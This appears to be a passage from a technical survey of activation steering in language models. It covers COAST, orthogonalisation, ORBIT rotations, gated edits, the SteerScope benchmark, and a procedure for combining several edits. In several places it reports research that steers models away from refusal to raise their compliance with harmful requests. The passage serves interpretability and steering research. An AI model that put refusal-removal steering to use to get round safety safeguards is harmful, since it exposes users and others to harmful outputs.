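Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the choice of edit as an optimisation problem. Their method, COAST, scales the activation $h$ to length 1 and looks for an edited activation $x$ that meets two conditions. It must also have length 1, and it must have a fixed alignment with the target direction $d$:

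$$\lVert x\rVert = 1, \qquad d^\top x = \alpha$$

For any other feature with direction $v$, the edit changes the activation's projection by $v^\top(x-h)$. COAST minimises the average square of this change over all the other features:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[v v^\top]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. If many features point roughly the same way, moving in that direction disturbs them all, so the penalty is large.

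Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so $\Sigma$ has to be estimated. One estimate uses an SAE's decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's average squared strength on ordinary text. This requires an SAE at every edited layer, and it ignores the tendency of some features to be active together. Nguyen and colleagues instead average $h h^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text. If each activation is a sum of features, this average contains the dictionary's terms plus a term for each pair of features active together.

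Using activations in this way penalizes movement more in directions where activations are usually large than in directions the model rarely uses. One could argue for penalizing rarely used directions more, since a shift in one of them may take the activation outside its normal range. The formula alone doesn't show which choice protects the model's behaviour better.

All the activations that meet both conditions lie on a smaller sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe with $d$ at the pole. COAST starts at the point on this sphere nearest to $h$. It calculates the gradient of $J$, removes the parts that would change the length or the alignment, and moves along the sphere in the direction that lowers $J$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this search reaches the best point if the steps are infinitely small, but in their experiments they took a single step.

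For example, let $d = (1,0,0)$, $h = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, and suppose that moving along the second coordinate does ten times as much damage as moving the same distance along the third. The nearest point on the smaller sphere is $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$. Excluding the change along the target, which is the same for every candidate, the damage from moving there is $0.16^2 + 0.1 \times 0.12^2 = 0.027$. The least damaging point, about $(0.6, 0.734, 0.319)$, is further from the original activation, but moving there does less than half as much damage (0.012).

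### How much COAST helps

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models away from refusal. They measured each model's compliance with harmful requests and its accuracy on six general tasks of 100 questions each. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector until the model complied with 30 to 40% of the requests lowered accuracy by 10 to 20%. Rotating the activation within one fixed plane preserved accuracy, but the model complied with less than 10% of the requests. Across the four models, COAST achieved up to 20% higher accuracy than addition at the same compliance rate.

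An ordinary rotation straight towards the target did almost as well as COAST. It stops at COAST's starting point, so it doesn't use $\Sigma$. The table gives averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance: rotation, COAST | Accuracy: rotation, COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7%, 52.1% | 66.0%, 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7%, 54.8% | 60.1%, 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6%, 6.9% | 71.4%, 71.4% |
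| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3%, 19.5% | 71.9%, 72.2% |

Most of the advantage over addition must therefore come from properties that COAST shares with this rotation. Both keep the activation's length. Both also multiply $\alpha$ by the size of the token's original alignment with the target, so an edit can weaken or reverse that alignment but never make it larger, a limit that plain addition lacked. The small gain from $\Sigma$ might grow with more than one step, and COAST is fast enough to try, since it slowed text generation by only 0.9 to 4.0%.

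The cost $J$ may still be useful as a warning. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of addition and COAST in Qwen2.5-14B, $J$ had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on all six tasks. But stronger edits do more damage by almost any measure, so the correlation may only reflect edit strength. Comparing edits of equal length would be a fairer test of whether $J$ predicts accuracy better than length does.

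### Why the damage from two edits need not add

Nguyen and colleagues consider one edit at a time, but their formula also implies something about joint edits. If two edits shift an activation by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, multiplying out the cost of the combined shift gives

$$(\delta_1+\delta_2)^\top\Sigma(\delta_1+\delta_2) = \delta_1^\top\Sigma\delta_1 + \delta_2^\top\Sigma\delta_2 + 2\,\delta_1^\top\Sigma\delta_2$$

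The last term is an interaction. Suppose there are only two coordinates, and moving along the first causes side effects four times as large as moving along the second.

| Edit | Shift | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | (1, −1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A and B | (2, 0) | 16 |
| A and the reverse of B | (0, 2) | 4 |

The damages from the separate edits sum to 10, but the joint damage is 16 in one case and 4 in the other. The shifts add exactly, so the interaction comes entirely from squaring their sum. It occurs even though A and B are perpendicular, because the cross term vanishes only when $\delta_1^\top\Sigma\delta_2$ is zero. The shift $(1, -4)$ meets this condition with A, although the two aren't perpendicular.

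Two edits that each cause damage $D$ can cause at most $4D$ together, and $K$ such edits can cause at most $K^2 D$. This worst case occurs when the edits disturb the same features in the same direction. If the cross terms are zero, the total is $KD$. An experimenter can calculate the cross terms before running any joint edit, although they predict damage only as well as $J$ does.

COAST could in principle handle two targets together by fixing the alignment with both and searching for one activation that meets both conditions. Its cost would then already include the cross term. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

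### Orthogonalising the vectors

A more common remedy is to make the steering vectors perpendicular. For two vectors of length 1, one subtracts from the second its projection onto the first:

$$v_2' = v_2 - (v_1^\top v_2)\,v_1$$

$v_2'$ has no linear overlap with $v_1$, so adding it does not move the activation along $v_1$. But removing the overlap also removes part of the second vector. If the cosine between the original vectors is 0.87, as for the power-seeking and coordination vectors described earlier, only 49% of the second vector's length remains. Scaling the remainder back up to length 1 gives a direction whose cosine with the original second vector is also 0.49, so it may no longer produce the same behaviour.

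As the earlier examples showed, perpendicular vectors can still change each other's target behaviours, and they can still interact in later layers.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with vectors for the Big Five personality traits. They compared the original vectors with five modified sets, ranging from partial removal of the overlap to complete orthogonality. They steered one trait at a time, up and down, and had a language model rate all five traits from 1 to 5. The table averages the results over the five steered traits. Each value is the absolute difference in ratings between steering up and steering down, so it can't exceed 4.

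| Model | Vectors | Change in steered trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Even when the vectors were perpendicular, steering one trait changed some other trait about as much as the target trait. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broader social axis, on which openness, agreeableness and emotional stability rise together. The judge may also contribute to these changes if it tends to rate a pleasant answer highly on every desirable trait.

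Fluency was lower with the modified vectors. For steering towards openness, it fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, but the 5.0 comes from the group's previous paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), so other differences between the experiments may have contributed. That paper reports that strict orthogonality made steering much less effective. The newer results show little loss of effectiveness for most traits, so the loss seems to depend on how one removes the overlap. Both studies steered one trait at a time, so their results concern side effects and can't show whether orthogonal vectors interact less.

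### Setting a position instead of adding a vector

Ogasawara and colleagues tested joint edits that combine a change of coordinates with a different kind of edit, which sets the activation's position along a trait's direction to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. A token that already shows the trait strongly then moves less. They measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of a second vector. The table shows the standard deviation of that score in logits, averaged over five pairs of strongly overlapping traits, with each trait in a pair scored in turn.

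| Method | Variation in the scored trait |
|---|---|
| adding both vectors | 1.51 |
| setting both positions, scored trait first | 0.98 |
| setting both positions, scored trait last | 0.36 |
| setting both positions in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

Setting positions helped more than changing the coordinates. Without the new coordinates, the two orders average 0.67, lower than 0.83. The new coordinates only make the order irrelevant. They can't remove the overlap, because each one still controls one of the original vectors. With a cosine of 0.87, raising the coordination coordinate by 1 still moves the activation by 0.87 along the power-seeking direction.

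Setting the scored trait last puts the activation at the same position along that trait's direction every time, but some variation in the score remains. This variation must come from the part of the second vector that lies outside that direction, either as a side effect or as an interaction.

The method improved the earlier attempt to make a model warm without being sycophantic, but the attempt still failed. With both edits, warmth rose from 30.0 to 43.0, well below the unedited model's 61.5. A version that adds vectors in the new coordinates reached 42.0. This is puzzling because, by the method's formulas, such an addition is identical to adding the original vectors. A difference in strength may explain the result.

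Hoppe and colleagues train the first vector on unedited activations, apply it, train the second on the resulting activations, and so on. Vectors trained this way overlap much less. However, each vector suits the edits that preceded it, so changing or removing one of those edits may make the vector less suitable.

### ORBIT's single rotation

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces the sum of several vectors with one rotation. For each behaviour, it takes two directions from contrasting prompts. The first is the average difference between activations that show the behaviour and activations that don't. The second is the direction along which individual differences vary most around that average. ORBIT then finds perpendicular directions that span all of these, and splits each activation into a part inside this joint space, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part outside it, $h_\perp$.

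ORBIT next checks which behaviours the token currently opposes. If $b_k$ is the main direction for behaviour $k$, scaled to length 1, the method calculates a gate

$$g_k = \max(0,\, -h^\top b_k)$$

which is zero if the token already leans towards the behaviour. It combines the directions using the gates as weights, and turns the inside part to point that way:

$$r = \sum_k g_k\, b_k, \qquad h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert} + h_\perp$$

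Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular directions, and the part of the activation in their plane has coordinates $(-3, -1)$. The gates are 3 and 1, and the rotation gives $(3, 1)$, which has the same length. If the token starts at $(3, 1)$, both gates are zero and ORBIT does not change it. ORBIT applies this edit twice in every layer and can add a small extra push afterwards. Without that push, the rotation had only a limited effect on tokens that initially had little of the behaviour.

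Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with summed steering vectors in three models, using one set of conversational tones and one set of personality traits. A language model rated each target behaviour from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows these ratings averaged over the three models and both sets.

| Behaviours steered | Unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT | Coherence: summed, ORBIT |
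|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 4.37 | 4.94 | 87.3, 88.8 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 3.98 | 4.88 | 86.2, 88.7 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 3.87 | 4.63 | 86.5, 87.9 |

ORBIT outscores summed vectors by 0.57 points for one behaviour, 0.90 for two and 0.76 for three. More than half of this lead is present with one behaviour, when there are no edits to combine. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest this is because a rotation that keeps the activation's length can act in every layer, while added vectors build up and have to be confined to a few. The joint rotation probably accounts for some of the rest, since four simpler ways of combining the edits failed to steer more than one behaviour. With three conversational tones, however, summed vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models.

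In Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT changed accuracy on most of six general tasks by less than 3 percentage points. But Ghasemi and colleagues did not rate non-target behaviours, so it remains unknown whether ORBIT affects them less than summed vectors do.

### Learned gates and the prompting baseline

A gate can also be learned from data. Gates should help joint edits in particular, because two edits act on the same token only when both gates are open, but there is little evidence that they do. MAT-STEER learns a gate for each behaviour, but when Ghasemi and colleagues trained it on pairs of personality traits, the average rating rose only from 1.42 to 1.51, compared with 3.08 for ORBIT. Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce MAT-STEER's published test, so the two methods' gains on that test aren't directly comparable.

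The evidence for single edits is better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, scoring them on 15 metrics in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. The methods include steering vectors, SAE features, rotations, gated edits, fine-tuning and prompts. Most methods had to make the model's answers express each of 500 concepts. The table shows results for five of the methods in the 2B model, on 50 of the concepts. Each value is the change in a score that runs from 0 to 2.

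| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt written by another language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| gated vectors in all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| gated vector in one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| trained vector in one layer, no gate | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| difference of average activations, no gate | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The gated vectors in all layers expressed the concepts best. The gate was probably not the main reason, because in a single layer the gated vector did worse on all three scores than the trained vector without a gate.

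No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt without also causing larger side effects. This held for both models when side effects were averaged with equal weight over eleven metrics, which cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. The researchers also tried a million random weightings of the metrics, and in more than 99.8% of them, no competing method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. With weightings that put most of the emphasis on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one.

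The side effects also grew when the prompts were in languages other than English. For 11 of 13 methods in the smaller model, answers in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish lost more relevance than answers in English, while the gain in the concept changed little for most methods.

Someone who only wants to change a model's behavior should therefore try a prompt before editing features. An edit makes more sense when a prompt's effect is too weak, the strength of the effect has to be adjustable, or the model tends to disregard the instruction. As noted earlier, steering a model toward a language and fewer refusals at once did better than a prompt. SteerScope tests only one concept at a time, so it doesn't show that several instructions in a prompt combine better than several vectors. Its results are also barely relevant to ablations, because a prompt can't remove a feature to reveal what it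 does.

### A procedure for joint edits

The following steps suit a handful of edits. The counts are for five edits.

1. **Fix the scale.** Choose the scores for the target behaviours and for the behaviours to protect, and decide how much loss is acceptable. Use differences in logits where possible. Set aside some protected behaviours and some prompts for the final check, and record the scores of the unedited model and of a good prompt.

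2. **Measure each edit alone.** Try at least three strengths and record every score, including those that the edit shouldn't affect. Five edits at three strengths take 15 conditions. If a score levels off or text quality starts to fall, the edit is already too strong to combine safely. In the tests by Ogasawara and colleagues, adding vectors at their original length lowered scores on truthfulness, toxicity and bias below those of the unsteered model. Limiting the strength recovered much of the loss.

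3. **Lower the strengths.** Use the weakest setting of each edit that achieves enough, because interactions shrink faster than single effects. The cost formula gives a cautious limit, since five equally damaging edits at a fifth of their strength can't cause more squared damage together than one of them causes at full strength.

4. **Test suspect pairs.** Start with pairs that push the same protected score, have a large cross term $\delta_1^\top\Sigma\delta_2$, or involve features that are often active together. Add a few random pairs, because two components that back each other up may both look harmless alone. Record the four scores that the interaction formula needs. Five edits have only ten pairs, so it is practical to test them all.

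5. **Fit pair terms.** Five edits can be on or off in 32 combinations. Measure them all at the chosen strengths, fit a model with one term per edit and one per pair to about 24 of them, and predict the rest. If the pair terms don't improve those predictions over summed single effects and a fitted additive model, leave them out. If they do, use them to decide which edit to weaken or drop. With many more edits, a pooled design can replace the full set of combinations.

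6. **Confirm the final combination.** Run exactly the chosen edits at exactly the chosen strengths on the behaviours and prompts set aside at the start. These should include long conversations and any other languages the model will meet. The scores used to choose the strengths will look too good, a problem that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* acknowledges in its own selection of strengths. If a protected behaviour has suffered, switch off one edit at a time, leaving the others on, to see which one to weaken.
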